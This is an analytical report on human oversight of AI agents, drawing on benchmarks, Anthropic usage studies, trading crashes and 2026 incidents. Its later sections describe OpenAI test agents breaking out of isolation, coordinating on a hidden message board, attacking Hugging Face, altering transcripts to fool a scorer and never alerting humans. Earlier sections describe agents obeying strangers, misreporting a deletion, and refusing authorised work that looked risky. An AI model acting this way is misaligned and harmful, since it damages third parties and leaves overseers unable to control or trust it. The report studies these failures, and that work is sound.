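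| Claude-3 | 91.4 | 52.1 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3 | 18.2 | 67.1 |

In a separate comparison, six models followed the rules between 94 and 99 per cent of the time when under no pressure. A request from someone senior lowered compliance by an average of 49 percentage points, vague instructions by 38, a deadline by 35 and a personal appeal by 29. Pressure therefore accounted for most of the failures.

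Zhao and colleagues call the difference between success and compliance the "Machiavellian Gap" and interpret it as evidence that agents break rules strategically. The scores can't establish that, because an agent that overlooks a rule gets the same score as one that breaks it knowingly. The conflict between success and compliance appears when an individual model comes under pressure. It doesn't generally appear when models are compared with each other, as the four that completed the most tasks all had higher compliance than the four that completed the fewest.

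The effect of seniority also complicates the idea of an obedient agent. An agent that skips encryption at the chief executive's request in such a scenario is obeying someone it really does work for. Her company wants the agent to stop when she tells it to, but doesn't want it to expose customers' data because she asks. A developer who trained agents simply to obey senior people might make them more likely to stop when told, but also more likely to break the law.

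### Single agents and groups

Zhao and colleagues also compared four ways of organising agents, all running on GPT-4o and all under the same combined pressure.

| Arrangement | Success (%) | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent that alternates reasoning and action | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Group whose members debate decisions | 89.1 | 70.3 |
| Group with fixed roles and procedures | 91.8 | 65.7 |
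| Group with a coordinator that divides up the work | 96.8 | 38.5 |

The group with a coordinator completed the most tasks but complied least. Zhao and colleagues think responsibility became diffuse because each agent concentrated on its own part and none considered the whole security policy. This is plausible, since an agent that only writes a database query may have no way of knowing that the coordinator will send the results to someone who shouldn't see them.

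But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the four arrangements also differ in their built-in instructions and in how much the agents talk. The debating group complied almost as well as the single agent, so groups don't necessarily comply less. How the agents divide and check their work seems to matter more than how many there are.

All the agents in a group worked on the same task for the same user, so these results don't show how rivalry affects compliance. A firm that judged agents only by the work they finished would prefer the group with a coordinator, whose completion rate was 8 points higher than the single agent's. It would not see the 34-point drop in compliance unless it checked the records.

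### Owners and strangers

An agent may receive conflicting orders from two people who both seem entitled to give them. In one of Munirathinam's tests, the server displayed its "keep out" notice, but the agent's instructions said that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code withdrew every time, though Claude Code was run only twice.

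The agents in *Agents of Chaos* dealt with many more people. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who could change or withdraw its permissions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven main cases, most of them failures.

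The agents carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One agent, called Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. In both cases, how the request looked seems to have mattered more than who made it.

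An owner can lose control of an agent even when it is trying to obey him. A researcher pretended to be the owner of an AI agent called Ash in two conversations. Ash noticed the deception in the first but not in the second, where it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave the impostor administrative access. Ash also accepted a set of rules from a non-owner, who could later change them. It refused to act on the new rules about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. Ash removed people from a chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down, which gave the non-owner some power to issue stop orders to other people's agents.

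In one case, the owner did regain control. Ash had published several researchers' names without their consent. After one of them complained, Ash deleted its records about the researchers and spent over an hour promising to leave its owner's chat server. The owner then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay.

The episode is weak evidence that Ash recognised its owner's authority, although it looks like final authority working as it should once the owner had noticed what was happening. Shapira and colleagues observed that their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The owner was the latest person to speak, and he spoke firmly, so Ash might have agreed just as quickly with a stranger who used the same tone.

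Shapira and colleagues trace such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a stable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. An agent's instructions can name its owner, but the model receives those instructions and a stranger's messages as one stream of text and can't reliably verify who wrote what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that developers usually train models to serve one user at a time, which gives the models no rule for settling conflicts between users. The models may therefore favour whoever uses the most assertive wording.

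The agents' reports were sometimes wrong too. Ash wiped its email set-up to protect a non-owner's secret and announced that the secret was gone, but its owner found that the message was still in the online mailbox. An overseer who relied on Ash's report would have been wrong about what Ash had done and whether the wipe had worked.

### When the agents refused

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. They refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored records, and one rejected more than fourteen variations on a false claim of special authority. In another test, a researcher wrote to two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him.

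The agents' way of checking was less sound. They asked the owner's usual chat account whether it still belonged to him, although that account was among those supposedly stolen. If the theft had been real, the agents would have obeyed the thief and ignored their owner, who would have had no way to convince them. A safeguard against false orders can therefore stop agents from obeying their rightful owner.

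Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents unusually wide access and did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people communicate directly with an agent. A firm could avoid some of these failures by following that advice, but it can't do so completely if the agent's job is to negotiate with customers, suppliers or competitors.

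Other tests have found the opposite fault, with agents refusing or delaying work they were authorised to do. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes several, including one in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. In another, when models misjudged an action, they far more often held up authorised work than let unsafe work through. Agents that judge a request mainly by how dangerous it looks would produce both these results and those in *Agents of Chaos*, because they would help a stranger with a harmless-looking request and refuse an alarming one from their owner. An overseer's most important orders may well look alarming, such as an order to cancel a large contract at once.

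Many tests also simplify the human's behavior. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a simulated user with a fixed intention and nearly scripted replies. The paper acknowledges that real principals change their minds, fail to answer, and can be influenced by how an agent presents a request. All three could happen within hours when a manager's rivals cut their prices.

### Opponents who are not competitors

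Real competitors would have a commercial motive to send false stop orders, which the researchers who attacked the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did not. If the kettle retailer's agent halted for any convincing message, a rival could take it offline on the busiest shopping day of the year. Munirathinam similarly recognises that a hostile server could use his own halt signal to manipulate an agent. But if the agent demanded strong proof of identity, the price might keep falling for several minutes while the pricing manager provided it.

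Stopping also did little harm in Munirathinam's tests, because nobody lost sales when a server check ended early. The game theory of deference suggests that an agent's willingness to wait can depend on what other agents are about to do, so an agent might obey less often in a price war than it did on the server. These experiments can't show whether obedience would fall, or by how much.

An enforced stop avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement of who is speaking. The retailer would still have to keep competitors from triggering it.

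## Studies of the people who supervise and delegate to agents

An agent that always obeys stop orders is safer only if someone gives the order in time. To do that, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, which may be hard after approving two hundred harmless actions that day. Much of the data on how people handle this comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents it studies, and most of it describes programmers.

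### Approving a dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people review these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals.

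Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. A classifier, software that checks each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

The testers' result fits *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. But the test can't distinguish people who read the command and trusted the agent from people who never read it. Training in what to distrust might help those who read it, while those who didn't probably need fewer approval requests.

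The testers also seemed to lose *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If the testers who clicked fastest were most likely to reach a fiftieth request, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

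None of the testers had their own code at risk, and a developer who might lose her company's database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to justify having the classifier replace most permission requests by default in its product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, or about 5 per cent. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. Requiring commands to pass both checks would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who saw far fewer requests might do better, but this test didn't include any such people.

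### One reviewer's hour

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can run out of time. The number of seconds she needs for each hour of the agents' work is

agents × actions per hour × seconds per review.

Suppose the kettle retailer now uses ten pricing agents, one for each department. Each agent proposes 60 price changes an hour, and the pricing manager needs 20 seconds to check a change. Checking them all would take her 10 × 60 × 20 = 12,000 seconds for every hour the agents work, but an hour has only 3,600. The firm must either employ four reviewers or accept that she will spend six seconds on each change. At 20 seconds each, she can keep up with only three agents.

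Her rivals can add to this load by starting a price war. If her agents respond by proposing four times as many changes, the firm needs 14 reviewers, and the manager falls behind fastest when she most needs to know what her agents are doing.

Software could pass only the riskiest tenth of the changes to her. On a normal day, that would be 60 an hour, which would take her 20 minutes to review. In the price war, it would be 240 an hour, which would take 80 minutes, so she would still fall behind, though much more slowly. She could reduce the load further by approving a rule instead of individual changes, such as letting the agents set any price above cost and reviewing only requests to go lower.

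Programmers have run into the same limit. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck when agents work for hours at a time or several work in parallel.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

A manager who reads 60 risky price changes an hour has more control than one who approves 600 without reading them. Counting approvals doesn't show which manager has more control, and it leaves out everything a manager does while the agent is working.

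Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Rejecting one plan can prevent dozens of actions. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since plans may need changes more often than routine commands do.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But interruptions rose too. Users with about ten sessions interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

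Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but both figures are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also set longer or harder tasks, which would create more occasions to interrupt in each turn.

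Many of the interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The figures don't measure how often users should have stepped in but didn't.

An agent can reduce this problem by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. But this works only when the agent recognises that it might be wrong, so the machine with a sign error in Carey's example would never have asked.

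Monitoring can replace approval when the overseer has time to react and can undo mistakes. Coding suits monitoring because a programmer can test the code before anyone uses it, whereas a pricing agent's mistake may reach customers at once. Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 8,000 of them (0.8 per cent) seemed irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. People were involved in at most 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude made all these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

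Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes. The company would benefit commercially if regulators agreed, but the review-load calculation also supports its conclusion, at least for agents that take hundreds of small, reversible actions. When an action is irreversible, a manager who only monitors the agent may learn of a mistake too late.

The usage data predate August 2026, when Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual users and small teams. Until then, users had to choose automatic approval, but a user who has it now may simply never have changed the settings.

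### Losing the ability to oversee

An overseer has to understand the work to interrupt at the right moment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee agents gradually lose that understanding.

Good oversight, in their account, requires sustained attention, an accurate picture of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to judge it. People maintain these abilities by doing the work, and they do less of it as the agent does more. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The machine handles routine cases and leaves people the rare, difficult ones, for which they are now badly prepared.

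Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could affect how agents are trained. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, but a tired overseer is more likely to approve a plan that is confidently worded and easy to skim. Agents trained on such approvals may learn to produce plans that discourage close reading, which would make the next overseer's judgement worse.

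Mitchell and colleagues collected no new data, so their argument depends on earlier studies, which support some steps better than others. The evidence that people rely too heavily on AI is fairly direct. In one study they cite, experienced developers who supervised programming agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

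Mitchell and colleagues cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that doctors who have worked with AI during bowel examinations lose skill at recognising abnormalities. It is an observational study at several medical centres, and can't exclude other causes as firmly as an experiment could. The doctors also used AI to help them examine patients, which is different from supervising an agent that acts by itself.

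Extending the findings from such users to people who oversee agents is therefore an inference. The feedback through training is also an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility. Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", goes further than the evidence. The studies they describe don't compare people who delegate a task and barely look at the result, and so get no practice, with reviewers who get some practice by working through each difficult decision.

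Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence that people do adapt, although it does not measure how well they judge.

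Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose can be used even if the overseer doesn't notice her own decline. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether she catches them, as in Anthropic's test. She can write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the work without AI. The employer can also make sure she doesn't gain from approving the output. The kettle retailer fails to do this when its manager answers to a boss about sales.

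These measures take paid time, so a firm whose rivals skip them has a reason to skip them too. Planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to punish people instead of giving them a rest.

### Bargaining without knowing the alternatives

Even an alert, skilled overseer can lack the information she needs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with each other on the company's messaging system, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

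Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The table shows how people with an Opus agent fared compared with people who had a Haiku agent.

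| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is balanced | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The median price was $12, so the price differences amount to about a fifth of a typical sale. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The averages may somewhat overstate Opus's advantage, because they include only completed deals and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

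Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is less firm than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the outcome of the Opus market and 11 preferred that of the Haiku market. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference, but a modest preference for Opus could easily produce it too. The participants may also have noticed the lower prices and cared more about which items they got.

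Letting the employees approve each deal would have prevented some mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, and he could easily have stopped that purchase. The owner of the broken bike would have had a harder decision. If her agent had brought her an offer of $38, she might well have accepted it, because she couldn't have known from the offer that another agent could get $65. Anthropic knew this only because it had run the market more than once.

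Even if the bike's owner could read every message in time and veto the deal, she might not know she had a reason to. In a real market, a firm with a better model could gain a few dollars on each trade without any single trade looking bad enough for the other side to intervene.

Telling agents to bargain hard didn't help much either. People who did so didn't sell more items or pay less for what they bought. They sold at higher prices, mainly because they had asked for more to begin with, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A seller would probably learn more by checking what similar bikes had sold for or asking a second agent for an offer.

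### Delegating when cooperation is at stake

People sometimes do better when they can't intervene. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) studied a game in which six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses the rest of their money.

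If all six give 2 units per round, they reach the target and keep 20 each. A player who gives nothing while the others make up the difference keeps 40. But if nobody gives anything, each player keeps only 4 on average.

Some participants played the game themselves. Others chose one of five ready-made agents or adjusted the settings of a simple one, and then watched it play without being able to change it. The agents followed fixed rules and were far simpler than a language model. For example, one gave 2 units every round, and another gave only if the other players had given a total of at least 10 in the previous round.

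| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that participants chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants adjusted | 8 | 87.5% |

Of the 23 delegating groups, 20 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups that played for themselves. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of delegation about one time in six, even if delegation made no difference. Also, the groups that played for themselves came from an earlier experiment.

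Han, Leibo and colleagues review this research in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) and call the improvement significant, though one of them also worked on the experiment. They think delegation helps because it commits people to a strategy. A player who sees others giving too little may get angry and stop contributing, while an agent keeps following its rule. Schelling's negotiator got a larger share by being unable to back down, but here the same inability seems to have helped the whole group.

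This explanation suggests that people might lose the benefit if they could overrule their agents, but Han and colleagues describe some evidence against that. In a later experiment, participants who could revise their agents' rules between games still kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round affected them less than it affected people who played for themselves.

Most participants in the original experiment said they would rather play the game themselves next time. Han and colleagues suggest this may be because some players ended up with much more money than others. The benefit also shrank when three people and three agents played together, and the people tended to assume that the agents gave less than they did.

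Delegation can also make people behave worse. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more likely to cheat when they acted through an agent, especially if they could leave the dishonesty implicit in its design. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds that an agent may carry out instructions that a human go-between would refuse. A principal may have all the information and power she needs and still prefer not to look. For instance, a sales director could give a pricing agent a profit target and never ask how the agent reaches it.

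Few experiments so far have studied people who supervise or delegate to agents. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which gave the AI structured authority to decide.

AI assistants can also influence people who make the decisions themselves. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played a similar game, making every decision themselves while AI assistants tried to persuade them. Messages that encouraged cooperation, tailored to each player's attitudes, raised contributions for the first few rounds. Messages that gave players excuses to be selfish lowered contributions by more, and for longer.

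## What happened in trading, pricing and the agent incidents of 2026

Computer programs competed with each other in financial markets long before language-model agents existed. These programs follow much simpler rules than today's agents, but people have had to stop them in a hurry. Official investigators have reconstructed two such cases in detail.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that an investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell 9 per cent of the number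 of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule works if heavy trading means that there are many buyers. That afternoon there were few, and fast trading firms' programs began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. If such trading raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with a 9 per cent target sells 4,500 in the next minute instead of 900. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

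The exchange's software then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, because further sales threatened to push the price outside a set range. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling for about six more minutes, so the pause seems to have worked even though nobody had stopped the program or found out what was wrong. The evidence for this is mostly the timing, since regulators couldn't test what would have happened without the pause.

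Stopping can also do harm, as it did in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the situation. This was prudent for each firm, but so many paused or withdrew at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

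Two years later, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, took 45 minutes to stop its system. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and that server still held old, faulty code. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the system sent millions of orders to the exchanges while processing 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

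Nobody disputed Knight's right to stop its own system, but its staff didn't know what was happening. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and the staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. The firm also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it was trading rather than cut it off from the exchanges, which would have required no diagnosis. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code started running there too.

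### Stop controls in trading

The SEC's Market Access Rule applied to Knight in 2012 and still applies to American brokers. It requires automatic checks that block an order before it reaches an exchange if the order would exceed the firm's preset limits or looks like a mistake. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected that limit to any automatic control. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

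American exchanges must also pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds. They halt all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 and 20 per cent.

The EU requires more of each firm. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately ("kill functionality"). It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A separate EU law, MiFID II, requires trading venues to be able to halt trading when a price moves sharply.

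Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had cancelled all its orders after ten minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then, though the loss would probably have been much smaller.

A firm that uses its own kill function also gives up trades that its rivals can still make. When an exchange halts trading, all the firms stop at once, so none of them loses trades to a rival. The pricing manager in the kettle market had no equivalent body that could pause all four sellers.

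### Petrol stations that had no reason to stop

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that pricing algorithms raised margins in the German petrol market, though nothing there looked like an emergency. How much this evidence means for human control depends on the economists' method.

No public record shows which stations bought the software or when. But German stations must report every price change to a public database, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within about four weeks of each other. Many of the shifts occurred in 2017, when the software became widely available.

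Adopting the software raised margins by about 9 per cent on average among stations with local competitors, but not among stations without any. This suggests that the software did more than help stations predict demand. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted it, but didn't rise when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, and Assad and colleagues think the algorithms may have learned in that time not to undercut each other.

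A station might buy software because its margins are already changing, which would make the software's effect look larger than it is. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a head office makes that decision for reasons that have little to do with any one town. But a head office that buys pricing software may change other things in the same year. The method can also misclassify stations, and it doesn't show what the algorithms were doing or whether any manager understood it. Collusion is a plausible explanation of the pattern, but Assad and colleagues didn't observe it directly, the way experimenters can in laboratory pricing games.

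Suppose a station earns 8 cents on each litre and sells 3 million litres a year. A 28 per cent rise in its margin would earn the owner about €67,000 more a year and cost a driver about €1.12 more on a 50-litre tank. If the study is right, an owner who switched the software off would lose that gain, and so would his rival.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved OpenAI agents built on language models. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards in order to evaluate them. The two companies weren't competing through these agents, and no customer was using them.

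OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

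In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes what its staff noticed and what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | Describes no stop |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
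| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity on the internal network | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

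The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it while it was happening. More than six weeks earlier, an internal team had seen agents messaging each other, which was early enough to change what the agents were doing. But even in early July, the leaders who were responsible for incidents and could have treated this as a serious one didn't realise that the message board existed or why messages between agents mattered.

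On 27 June, responders had an alert and a correct explanation of much of its cause, and they could have recommended stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why they advised against stopping it. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were bound to do suspicious things. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

By the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, but within a day agents had found others and were back on the internet. The fixes had changed the software service, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out.

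This happened partly because many of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

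Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents wrote to each other. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

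The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the task, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

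This false belief matters for oversight because people often assume that an agent will behave better if it expects someone to check its work. Some of these agents responded by trying to falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the alterations they found were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at people, but an overseer who relied on those transcripts would have read about some events that never happened.

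One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them for the others. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent repeated the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack soon rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. By 13 July, agents had run their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

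Many agents recognised that they had no permission to do this, but their doubts rarely changed what they did. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

The agents did sometimes obey each other. They had developed commands, including HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with one another's work. When one agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped it. Another time, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied. A human overseer given 40 seconds could also miss the chance to object.

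Nobody at OpenAI is known to have posted a stop order on the board. The email episode suggests that some agents would have respected one, but they might equally have dismissed it as a trick. Any agent could post under any name, and the agents began to sign their messages only on 13 July, after one accidentally impersonated another.

### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, and only three to six agents that considered it. One of these decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another wrote that there was no user to notify. Some treated the message board as the authority. For example, one agent found a private key in the logs and asked the other agents to contain the problem.

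In Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server, by contrast, agents often asked for a human to intervene. One important difference is that these agents had conflicting orders and needed somebody to choose between them, whereas OpenAI's agents shared a goal that a human would probably have stopped them from pursuing. An agent that asks for help when it is stuck may therefore say nothing when it is succeeding at something forbidden. It is unclear whether an obvious way to report problems would have changed this, but the agents that mentioned having no such route didn't look for one.

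Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the search. Three people could not read a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They agreed their seven questions with OpenAI, which had asked for one of them. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though it did not pay for the work.

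### How it ended

The attack began to fade at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on, and some downloaded Hugging Face's source code early the next day. Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI's agents, but it then locked them out by revoking the credentials they were using.

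OpenAI stopped its first runs six days after that, because of activity on its own network, and agents had continued to break into its systems in the meantime. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping only the agents that stole the keys would have left the keys for others to find.

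After OpenAI decided to stop, it took time to find everything it needed to shut down. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still in use and shut that down too.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but responders did receive an alert on 27 June, and the run continued. The change to how staff respond to alerts seems more important. Those who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

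Under that arrangement, a suspicious run continues only if a human decides it should, which is closer to approval than to monitoring. In June, such a run continued until a human decided to stop it. OpenAI will now stop some good runs unnecessarily, and a company racing its rivals might come to resent that. The incident doesn't show whether competitive pressure influenced the choices in June and July.

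### The UK institute's 122 runs

Less than a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also went beyond the limits of a test. Like the OpenAI incident, this happened during an evaluation, not a commercial contest. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what not to do online.

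AISI tested seven models on two hacking challenges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent, it found agents taking unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

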